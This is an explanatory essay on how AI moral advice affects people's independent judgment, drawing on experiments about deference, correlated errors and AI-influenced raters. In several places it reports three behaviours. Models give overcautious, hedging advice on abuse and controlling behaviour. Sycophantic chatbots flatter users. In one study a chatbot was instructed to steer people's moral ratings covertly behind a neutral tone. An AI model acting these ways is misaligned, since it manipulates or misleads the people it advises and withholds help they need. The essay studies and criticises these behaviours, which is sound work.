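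Trainees who had used AI only in training did better than those who had never used it, but their errors were slightly more dependent. This pattern appeared again in a second experiment with 240 other trainees. Those who had learned from AI-labelled scans fell 5.8 points short of the independent benchmark, while those without AI fell 5.2 points short. But trainees who used the AI for the first 15 diagnoses and then worked without it fell only 2.6 points short on the last 15. Practising on cases with both the AI's opinion and one's own may leave people with more varied habits of judgment than learning from the same AI-labelled examples.

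One difference between cancer diagnosis and moral advice is that developers can check an AI's diagnoses against confirmed results. Surgery or three years of follow-up established whether each of the 30 patients had cancer, and the developers had trained the AI on more than 40,000 cases with confirmed diagnoses. No laboratory test can confirm whether Ruth should have broken her promise. Developers can train a chatbot to give moral verdicts that people approve of, but approval doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

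The trainees could also see the whole scan, so if the AI had marked a harmless spot, they still had the evidence against it in front of them. When Ruth asks about her promise, she sees mainly what the chatbot mentions. She has her own knowledge of Lena, but nothing prompts her to use it.

The trainees also had a reason to look for mistakes. In the hospital experiment, the researchers paid a bonus to the top 3% and warned everyone who had the AI's help that it could be wrong. In the die-rolling experiment, people earned more by accepting bad advice. Someone who wants to hear that she was right in a quarrel is more like the die-rollers than the trainees.

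These differences don't rule out a similar benefit for moral judgment. If a community's members all overlook the same consideration, a chatbot could make their errors rarer and less alike by mentioning it. But the cancer result depended on people catching most of the adviser's mistakes, and researchers haven't shown that people do this with moral advice.

### Have moral verdicts across society become more alike?

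No known study measures whether moral judgments across a population have become more alike since chatbots spread. The evidence that AI advice reduces independence therefore comes from experiments and calculations, not from an observed change in society.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which compares language models' advice with that of an online community, argues that moral diversity may erode if people keep getting the same kind of response, even if no single answer does much harm. For example, models hedge most on topics such as abuse and controlling behaviour, where the community is most inclined to tell people to leave. If the community is right about those cases, many people could get the same overcautious advice. But this difference in advice shows only what might happen to people who consult the models.

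An experiment suggests that the change might be more complicated than this prediction implies. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about dilemmas after talking to one of three AI systems. With all three systems, participants' priorities shifted towards more personal values while they were using the AI. Yet the researchers did not detect any convergence in the advice. Each participant borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation, and the conversations differed because participants asked different questions. The shift in values had faded by the next task.

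People can be pushed the same way on average and still give varied advice. Failing to detect convergence in 200 pieces of advice doesn't prove there was none, but it is a reason not to infer convergence just because people were pushed the same way.

Measuring the change across a population would be hard even with good surveys. People who never use a chatbot may still hear its advice from friends who do. Sourati, a researcher quoted by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, argues that non-users may also feel pressure to think and speak like everyone around them. If so, comparing users with non-users would understate the effect. Comparing society before and after ChatGPT could overstate it, since a war or an election can also bring people's moral views together.

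### When the people who rate AI have taken its advice

Developers also rely on human judgment to correct AI before they release it. They train models partly on people's ratings, so raters who notice a mistake in a model's moral advice can rate that advice lower. But raters who have taken advice from that model or a similar one may share its mistakes and reward them.

In the earlier example of a shared adviser, about 37% of people were right when the adviser was wrong, compared with 60% without advice. If those people were raters, most would favour the mistake, and the developer would train the next model to repeat it.

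The ratings would also make the model look better than it is. With the same numbers, where the model is right on 80% of questions, unaided raters would agree with it 56% of the time. If 38% of them adopted its verdicts, agreement would rise to 73%. A developer who used agreement with people to test the model's moral judgment would mistake this 17-point rise for an improvement in the model.

Moral advice can sway the people rating it, even if they haven't consulted a chatbot beforehand. They have to read the advice to rate it, and reading a single answer changed many verdicts in the footbridge experiments. Showing raters two answers with opposite verdicts should reduce this problem, since each answer gives them a reason to doubt the other. Showing two answers helps much less if both come from the same model and reach the same verdict.

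Evidence for the whole loop is indirect. Experiments show that advice can change people's moral verdicts and that people rate flattering replies more highly, but they test these steps separately. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings may be one reason different companies' models make similar errors, though he didn't test this. To test the loop directly, researchers could have people rate the same moral answers with and without a model's advice, then train a copy of the model on each set of ratings and compare the copies' mistakes.

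## Is it a mistake to follow an adviser who judges better?

People usually take advice because they hope to make fewer mistakes. If a chatbot judges moral questions better than most of its users do, those who follow its advice will do the right thing more often. Anyone who tells them to rely on their own judgment needs to explain why that is worth the extra mistakes.

Suppose Marta, a hospital pharmacist, discovers that her colleague and friend Daniel twice signed for a safety check on a patient's medicine without doing it. Nobody was harmed. Daniel is worn out from looking after his dying father, and he could lose his job if reported. Marta can't decide whether to report him, so she asks an AI.

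### Advice based on the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would work out what a person should do according to her own principles. They argue that people often fall short of their own standards. Marta, for example, may not know how often a skipped check leads to a wrong dose. Friendship may bias her, since last year, when a colleague she disliked skipped a check, she reported it without hesitating. Even if she decides to report Daniel, she may lack the nerve.

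The adviser would ask Marta what she considers right in various situations and derive rules from her answers. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit those rules. If she believes in treating similar cases the same way, it would advise her to report Daniel too, unless his circumstances differ in a way that matters by her own standards.

Giubilini and Savulescu base their artificial advisor on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and never contradicts himself. Firth's observer reaches the same verdict for everyone, but the advisor's verdicts would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so people with different principles could get different advice. Experts would set some limits, such as a rule against recommending killing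 or theft.

Some of the advice would strike users as wrong, which Giubilini and Savulescu consider a benefit. Marta might find that her rules didn't allow for mercy and revise them, or she might keep the rules and change her mind about Daniel. When such adjustments bring a person's principles and judgments about particular cases into agreement, philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

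An adviser like this should make people's errors less alike than a chatbot that gives everyone the same verdict would, but its users would still share any mistakes in its facts. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest ready-made versions, such as a Catholic one and a utilitarian one, and software that learns from the choices of people with similar values. Members of the same community would then share an adviser.

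Today's chatbots fall well short of the proposal. The proposed advisor must give the same answer whenever the principles and facts are the same, but GPT-4o gave conflicting answers when Pfeffer and colleagues repeated one trolley question word for word. A sycophantic chatbot might also praise Marta's loyalty to Daniel, whereas the proposed advisor would remind her of the colleague she reported last year. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a version of the advisor that combines several language models.

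### What people think of the advice

People already rate ordinary chatbots' moral advice highly. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have been trained on Appiah's answers. They showed it one of his replies as an example of his style.

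In a 2023 pilot study, ethicists, clergy, business students and members of the public judged the advice without knowing who had written it. They rated the two sources about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The preference was clear only among the public (59.6%). The figures for the experts (55.5%) and the students (51.3%) were compatible with an even split, and only 17 experts took part.

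The main study divided 642 other people into three groups. One group, asked before seeing any advice, said they would rather hear from an AI than a human expert in 27% of dilemmas. The other two groups read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They favoured the AI's advice in 47% of choices when the sources were labelled and 54% when they weren't. The 27% and 47% figures aren't quite comparable, because the groups answered different questions. The 47% and 54% figures are comparable, and suggest that the AI label reduced the share of choices favouring the AI's advice by about 7 percentage points.

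Dillion and colleagues (2025) got a stronger result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people in their first study rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary people. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, and GPT-4o scored higher than Appiah on almost everything except nuance. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of those columns may have appeared before the model's training ended, so it could have seen Appiah's answers.

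These results support a reasonable argument for AI advice. Many thoughtful people take Appiah's column seriously, and if ethicists and clergy can't tell that a chatbot's advice is any less useful, it seems to deserve some of the same respect. Appiah can answer only a few letters, and without a chatbot, someone like Marta would usually ask a friend who also knows Daniel, or ask nobody.

But high ratings don't show that the advice is correct. Readers judge advice by the moral views they already hold, so an adviser can get high ratings by telling them what most people think. Appiah himself attributed the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average", according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* An adviser like that would correct people whose moral mistakes are unusual, but it would also repeat any mistake that most of its culture makes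 and persuade people who had rightly rejected that mistake to accept it.

Good writing can also raise the ratings. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the wording together. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes the same criticism of the experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, in which people preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning. Maier, one of the researchers who found that models tend to favour inaction, told PsyPost that advice can seem compelling without being more sound.

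### Taking a moral view on trust

Suppose, though, that the AI does judge such cases better than Marta. It tells her to report Daniel, and she believes it without asking why. Philosophers call this moral deference. Many find it odd, though few would object if she relied on the AI to tell her how often skipped checks cause harm.

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that Marta would gain knowledge but lack moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. If Marta understood why she should report Daniel, she could explain the reasons in her own words and work out what to do in a similar case. For example, she could say whether it would matter if he had skipped a check on a training exercise with no patient involved. Being told the right answer doesn't by itself give her those abilities.

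Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a colleague reports Daniel because patients depend on the checks, and Marta reports him because the AI told her to, both do the right thing, but only the colleague's act has full moral worth. Howell (2014) argues in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that the loss from deferring is in a person's character. Marta might know that she should report Daniel but feel nothing for the patients, leaving her new belief unconnected to the rest of her moral outlook.

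*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) rejects the idea that moral deference is a special problem. People often ask friends for moral advice because they suspect their own bias or think the friend judges such things better. In one of Sliwa's cases, a girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a classmate or bullying her, so she asks someone outside the group. Sliwa argues that more reflection could make matters worse, because the bias that made the girl seek advice could also lead her to rationalize. Marta has the same problem with Daniel, so more reflection could make her judgment worse too.

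Sliwa thinks something other than deference is wrong in the examples that make it look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child or his new suit is alarming because he doesn't already know, but given that he doesn't, he should ask. In other examples, people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later. And on questions that divide informed people, such as whether to eat meat, one person's answer gives little reason to defer, because another equally reliable person would have said the opposite. By that standard, participants in the footbridge experiments had little reason to defer to anyone. Marta has more reason to defer if most people who have thought about safety checks agree about cases like hers.

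Sarah McGrath (2011), whom Sliwa quotes, sees a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If some of these facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because we usually think the adviser is no better placed to judge than we are. If that is right, proof that an AI judged better should remove much of the suspicion.

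The strongest argument for deference is that a moral mistake can hurt other people. Enoch (2014), in *Moral Deference*, argues that everyone has a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so we must sometimes defer to a moral expert. Suppose Marta misjudges 20 such cases in 100 and the AI misjudges 10. If she insists on working it out alone, she improves her understanding but doubles the risk of wronging Daniel or the patients, who would bear most of the harm.

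The two sides disagree less about what Marta should do than this suggests. Hills accepts that some people do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Howell allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice, even if reaching the same knowledge unaided would have been better. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony gives people knowledge but not understanding, they wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it.

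A chatbot usually gives reasons as well, and Hills doesn't object to advice that people assess critically, but they may not assess it. In the follow-up to the first ChatGPT experiment, people followed a bare recommendation at least as often as one with an argument. A better check on Marta's understanding would be whether she could handle the training exercise without asking again.

### When each person gains and the group loses

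These arguments concern one person and one adviser. Now suppose that Marta and two other pharmacists each know what Daniel did, and each decides separately whether to report him. As before, each misjudges 20 cases in 100 and the chatbot misjudges 10. If their errors are unrelated except when they follow the same chatbot, the chances are:

| Pharmacists who follow the chatbot | Nobody reports, when reporting is right | Somebody reports, when reporting is wrong |
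|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 49% |
| One | 0.4% | 42% |
| Two | 2% | 28% |
| All three | 10% | 10% |

The first pharmacist to follow the chatbot halves her own risk of error and makes both group failures less likely. When the third follows it, she also halves her own risk, but the group then depends entirely on the chatbot, and the chance that a real danger goes unreported rises from 2% to 10%.

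Whether this is a loss depends on whether an unjustified report is worse than an unreported danger. Following the chatbot protects Daniel, because if three people decided independently, at least one would often make an unjustified report. But a manager can look into such a report and drop it, which can't happen with a danger nobody reports. If the unreported danger is much worse, all three people can have good reason to defer to the chatbot and still leave the patients less safe.

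Enoch's principle doesn't settle the third pharmacist's choice, because it applies only when other things are equal. If she defers, her own risk of doing wrong falls, but the risk to patients rises fivefold. If she cares mainly about the patients, she has a reason to decide for herself even though her judgment is worse than the chatbot's. In practice she probably doesn't know whether the other two have asked the same chatbot, so she can't tell whether deferring will help or harm.

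Hills values moral understanding for the individual's sake, but it may also protect the group, because someone who can apply the reasons herself is more likely to notice when the advice doesn't fit the case. Even so, Ruth and Omar could both have explained the chatbot's reasons and still made the same mistake.

### Why relying on a doctor is different

Patients, like people who consult the same AI, rely on advice from shared sources. Thousands of doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so they can all make the same mistake, but few people conclude that patients should diagnose themselves.

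One reason is that later results can reveal a medical mistake, as with the lung scans. A trial can show that a drug doesn't work even when every doctor and patient believes it does, so correcting the mistake doesn't require patients to have independent opinions.

Part of the AI's advice to Marta can be tested in the same way. If it says that skipped checks rarely matter, hospital records can prove it wrong. But no record can show how much weight she should have given to Daniel's exhaustion or to their friendship. If she reports him and he loses his job, that is bad for him whether or not she was right. Evidence of a moral mistake would have to come largely from somebody's judgment, perhaps Daniel's complaint or Marta's later regret, and the same chatbot may have influenced that judgment too.

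### Testing an adviser whose users have learned from it

Researchers commonly test a model's moral judgment by comparing it with people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared the ratings of two OpenAI models with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations. Those gaps would also shrink if people adopted the models' views, just as agreement rose in the earlier example after raters took a model's advice.

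Replacing the public with experts doesn't solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would say. Even if its predictions were perfect, the trainer could still be wrong.

Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a related "bootstrapping problem", that someone who changes her own moral capacities has no independent standpoint from which to judge whether they have improved. They think an external adviser is easier to assess than a change in oneself, but they concede that using one doesn't solve the problem, because Marta would judge its advice by the same principles she had given it. The problem is worse with a chatbot that has already changed her principles.

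Researchers can test an AI adviser in some ways that don't depend on its users' opinions. They can check its factual claims, reword a question to see whether its verdict changes, and test whether its advice follows from the principles a user stated beforehand. Failing these tests would be strong evidence against an adviser, but passing them wouldn't prove it reliable, because it could apply a bad principle consistently to accurate facts.

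More persuasive evidence would come from cases where the adviser contradicts common opinion. Researchers could recruit people who haven't had its advice, give them the best human-written arguments on both sides, and ask for their verdicts after a few weeks. If they tended to move towards the adviser's verdict without knowing what it was, that would suggest its verdict accounts for something most people miss. An adviser that merely reflected the cultural average would not pass this test. The participants could all share a prejudice, so the evidence would be stronger if the result held in several societies.

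Such a test would require only about 400 randomly chosen people to go without AI advice, enough to estimate what share of people accept a verdict to within 5 percentage points. It would be harder to find people who hadn't absorbed the advice from friends, colleagues or the news. Developers would also need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model. The more widely people had trusted the previous version, the harder it would be to find anyone whose judgment it hadn't shaped.

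## What helps people keep their own judgment when they use AI advice?

People can use chatbots and still make their own judgments. They can form a view before they ask, use a chatbot that doesn't give verdicts, compare several models, or learn to judge advice better. Some of these measures would mainly make people's judgments more accurate, while others would mainly make their errors less alike, which is what independence requires.

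### Deciding before asking

Before opening the chatbot, Ruth could have written down that she wouldn't tell Lena's manager because she had promised not to. She would then have known whether the advice had changed her mind, which participants in the first ChatGPT experiment were bad at judging. With her reason on paper, she might also have noticed that the chatbot barely mentioned it.

Such records are useful to a group even if every member later follows the advice. Suppose each member of an 11-person committee is right 60% of the time, and an adviser is right 80% of the time. If the members record their verdicts before reading the advice, their majority is right about 75% of the time. The majority agrees with the adviser on about 65% of questions, and their shared verdict is right on about 92% of those, provided that the members' errors are unrelated to the adviser's. The other 35% are the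 questions worth discussing. If the members vote only after reading the advice, their agreement with the adviser is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because the advice produced some of that agreement.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a simulation study of teams that include AI agents, describes a case in which no one can tell from the public record why two reviewers agree. One may have copied the other, or both may have made the same mistake for the same reason. Collecting verdicts separately prevents copying but not shared mistakes. For example, committee members who have talked to the same chatbot for months may share its leanings even on a question they haven't asked it yet.

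Keeping a record is different from resisting bad advice. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision and make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Another example is a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

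Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing conditions, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

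| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing barely changed average accuracy. But people repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes, so they must have missed slightly more of the questions it got right. Their errors therefore became less alike. If two friends had both used the AI, and their errors were otherwise unrelated, at least one would have been right on 15% of the questions the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion at once, and on 47% with forcing. Without the AI, the figure would have been 74%, so forcing reversed only about half of the drop caused by the AI's advice.

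The three versions of forcing gave no detectably different results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best one. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation.

They also report a trade-off, in which people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs). That difference could be due to chance. The researchers also found that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. This was true for the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, but both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove.

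Choosing low-carbohydrate food is not a moral question, and the picture gave participants everything they needed to catch the AI's mistakes. In the moral experiments, the estimated adoption shares fell in a similar range whether people decided before or after reading the advice, so deciding first offered little visible protection. It may still help, because those estimates come from different people, cases and styles of advice. Measuring how much it helps would require assigning the order at random.

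A proposal by Landes and colleagues, cited by Tamura and colleagues, could explain why an earlier verdict gives so little protection. They suggest that people check a model's answer for obvious errors and, if they find no fatal flaw, defer to anything that seems good enough. Someone who reads advice this way isn't weighing it against her own reasons. Writing those reasons down would help only if she reread them before deciding.

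### Chatbots that hold back a verdict

A chatbot that declines to answer moral questions can't make its users' verdicts alike, because it gives them no verdict to adopt. It also can't correct their mistakes. Marta, the pharmacist who misjudges 20 cases in 100, would get no help from an adviser that misjudges only 10 if it declined to answer. And a chatbot can decline only the questions it recognises as moral. If Ruth asks for help wording an email to tell the manager about Lena's plans, the chatbot may write it without treating the request as a moral question.

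Setting out both sides seems a better compromise, because users get help and still have to decide. But a balanced answer can leave the same thing out for everyone. For example, the chatbot could have given Ruth two arguments for telling the manager and two against, all about the team's workload.

People might then overlook considerations they would have thought of alone. Suppose 60% of people in Ruth's position would think of the promise unaided, but half of those people would drop it after reading a list that looks complete. The chance that two friends both overlook it would rise from 16% to 49%, even though the chatbot takes no side. These numbers are invented, but the risk is real if people read advice as Landes and colleagues suggest, because an omission is not an obvious error.

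Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, want the AI to ask users questions. They object that the adviser proposed by Giubilini and Savulescu leaves people too passive. Once users have told it their principles, they can only accept or reject its conclusions, and it never asks whether the principles are any good. If it stopped working, they would judge no better than before they used it.

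In their design, the user always gives the first answer and has the last word. In between, the assistant examines her reasoning. If Marta says that she won't report Daniel, it might question her in several ways:

- On the facts, it could ask how she knows that skipped checks rarely cause harm, and show her evidence if she is wrong.
- On her concepts, it could ask whether by "loyalty" she means supporting Daniel or hiding what he did.
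- On her logic, it could point out that she reported another colleague last year and ask what makes this case different.
- On plausibility, it could tell her if her view departs a long way from common sense or the law.
- On her own condition, it could warn her that she has slept badly and may be thinking less clearly.

It would also advise her on how to carry out her decision. Older teaching software did some of this. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop the treatment they had imposed on him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and repeatedly asked students whether the doctors should do as he wished, each time adding information that might change their minds. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later developed the proposal into SocrAI, a conversational bot that would question its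 user continuously.

The design mainly protects independence in the everyday sense, because Marta has to think for herself. The assistant's questions determine whether it also keeps people's errors uncorrelated. If the assistant never asks about promises, users may overlook them, just as they may when a balanced answer leaves them out. But the user's first answer may mention reasons the assistant would not have raised, and the assistant can then follow up on them.

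Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent the assistant from favouring particular values. But *AI Moral Enhancement*, a later article that discusses their design, points out that the plausibility check brings in moral content even though the assistant would present it neutrally. The check also gives an extra challenge only to people who depart from common opinion. If some of them give way, verdicts will drift towards what most people already think, including on questions that most people get wrong. An assistant could avoid this by challenging conventional answers just as hard.

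A chatbot can also use questions to steer people deliberately. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to argue covertly against people's moral ratings. Its instructions were to sound neutral and calm, avoid taking sides, end each round with a key question and never reveal which way it was pushing. People's ratings still moved within five minutes. A neutral tone and a closing question therefore don't guarantee neutrality, though the experiment can't isolate the effect of the questions because the chatbot also offered new perspectives.

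Lara and Deckers offer guidelines for future software but report no results from a working assistant. Their proposal therefore doesn't show whether people who answer an assistant's questions reach better or more varied verdicts than people who read a recommendation. Some users might also find the questions tiresome and go back to a chatbot that tells them what to do.

### Asking several models

Someone who doubts one chatbot can put the same question to others. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, the majority will be more reliable than any one of them, by the jury theorem. Sasahara and colleagues show that the answers may look less reassuring than they should. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but in about 61% of cases the user sees at least two advisers on each side.

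The 61% is the chance that two or more of the 20 advisers are wrong. The chance that none is wrong is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the chance that exactly one is wrong is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19, or about 27%. When two or more are wrong, the majority is still almost always right, so a user who takes any disagreement to mean that AI can't answer the question would reject excellent advice most of the time.

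A close vote is a reason for caution. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% when the vote is 8 to 6.

Unanimity is more misleading than a split when the advisers share blind spots, and models from different companies share some slants, such as a preference for doing nothing. Suppose a user asks three chatbots that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, about one unanimous answer in 65 is wrong. If instead half of each chatbot's errors come from a shared blind spot that makes all three wrong on the same 10% of questions, about one unanimous answer in seven is wrong, although each chatbot is still right 80% of the time.

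The user might notice that the three chatbots agree suspiciously often. Independent chatbots with this accuracy would disagree on 48% of questions, while chatbots with the shared blind spot would disagree on only 27%. Sasahara and colleagues call this kind of shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of shared error, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. The comparison requires knowing how accurate the chatbots are, and nobody has a reliable figure for that on moral questions.

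They also limit their analysis to questions with a correct answer, and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. On a question like the footbridge dilemma, disagreement between models may be the most useful part of their advice, because it shows the user that there is a serious case on the other side.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such panels. Their 348 participants made predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each person did one kind of task 50 times. Each time, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

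People did better with three advisers than with one on incomes (74% right compared with 71%) and on dating (a median of 68% compared with 64%), but there was no detectable difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not detectably more helpful than one on any task. When the five split 3 to 2, people's answers didn't improve.

The next table shows how often people who disagreed with the advice switched to it. For panels of three, the advice is the majority's answer.

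| Task | Was the advice right? | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 51% | 79% | 40% |
| Income | Yes | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | No | 27% | 58% | 25% |
| Reoffending | Yes | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | No | 44% | 68% | 35% |
| Dating | Yes | 42% | 59% | 37% |

When three AIs all gave the wrong answer, people abandoned a correct answer 58 to 79% of the time, much more often than when a single AI was wrong. Someone who consults three similar models to be safe may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake they share than someone who consults one. All the participants had recorded their own answer first, so doing that alone wasn't enough to protect them from a unanimous panel, though it may have helped.

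When one AI on a panel disagreed with the rest, people switched to the majority's answer about half as often, much as a single ally helped people resist the group in Asch's experiments. But people became only a little more selective, because they followed right advice less often as well as wrong advice. Across the three tasks, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer about 68% of the time whether it was right or wrong. With one AI dissenting, they switched an average of 38% of the time when the majority was right and 33% when it was wrong.

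The dissent in Tsuchiya and Baba's study came from the AIs' own predictions rather than random assignment, so part of the difference may come from the cases. Profiles that mislead all three advisers may also mislead people. Each combination of task and panel size also had only about 30 participants. And although a wrong prediction about a defendant could do harm in a real court, the question was factual and had a known answer. People might respond differently to a panel that disagrees about a moral question, such as whether to break a promise.

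Even a good panel of AI advisers doesn't make people's judgments independent if everybody consults the same one. The majority of three unrelated advisers, each right 80% of the time, is right about 90% of the time, so a large group that relies on that panel will be wrong on about one question in ten instead of one in five. But its members will all be wrong on the same questions. Their errors would be less alike if they consulted different panels, which requires models that make different mistakes. It may be easier to ask a friend who hasn't yet heard the AI's advice.

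### Teaching ethics and the limits of AI

Krügel and colleagues argue that people need ethical literacy as well as digital literacy. Digital literacy includes knowing that a chatbot can write a plausible case for either side without being committed to it. That knowledge wouldn't have been enough in the footbridge experiments, where people followed the same advice at least as readily when they thought it came from a moral advisor. If people take advice to escape a hard choice, as the researchers suspect, they also need to be able to work through the choice themselves.

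The researchers propose this training but don't test it. Warnings about biased writing assistants failed, which is a reason to doubt that the training would work. But a warning of a few sentences is much less than a course in ethics, and it doesn't teach anyone how to find the weak point in an argument.

According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies indicate that teaching doctors about common errors of reasoning improves their diagnoses less than interrupting them as they decide. A person can understand an error well and still make it when tired or in a hurry.

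Whether a course made people's judgments more independent would depend on what it taught. Students who learned the right answers to standard cases would share any mistakes in the syllabus, just as users of one chatbot share its mistakes. If the course instead taught them to ask who else is affected and what an argument has left out, they could each draw on their own knowledge of a case and notice different things. Teachers could also make the first precaution a habit by having students write down a verdict and their reasons before they consult a chatbot.
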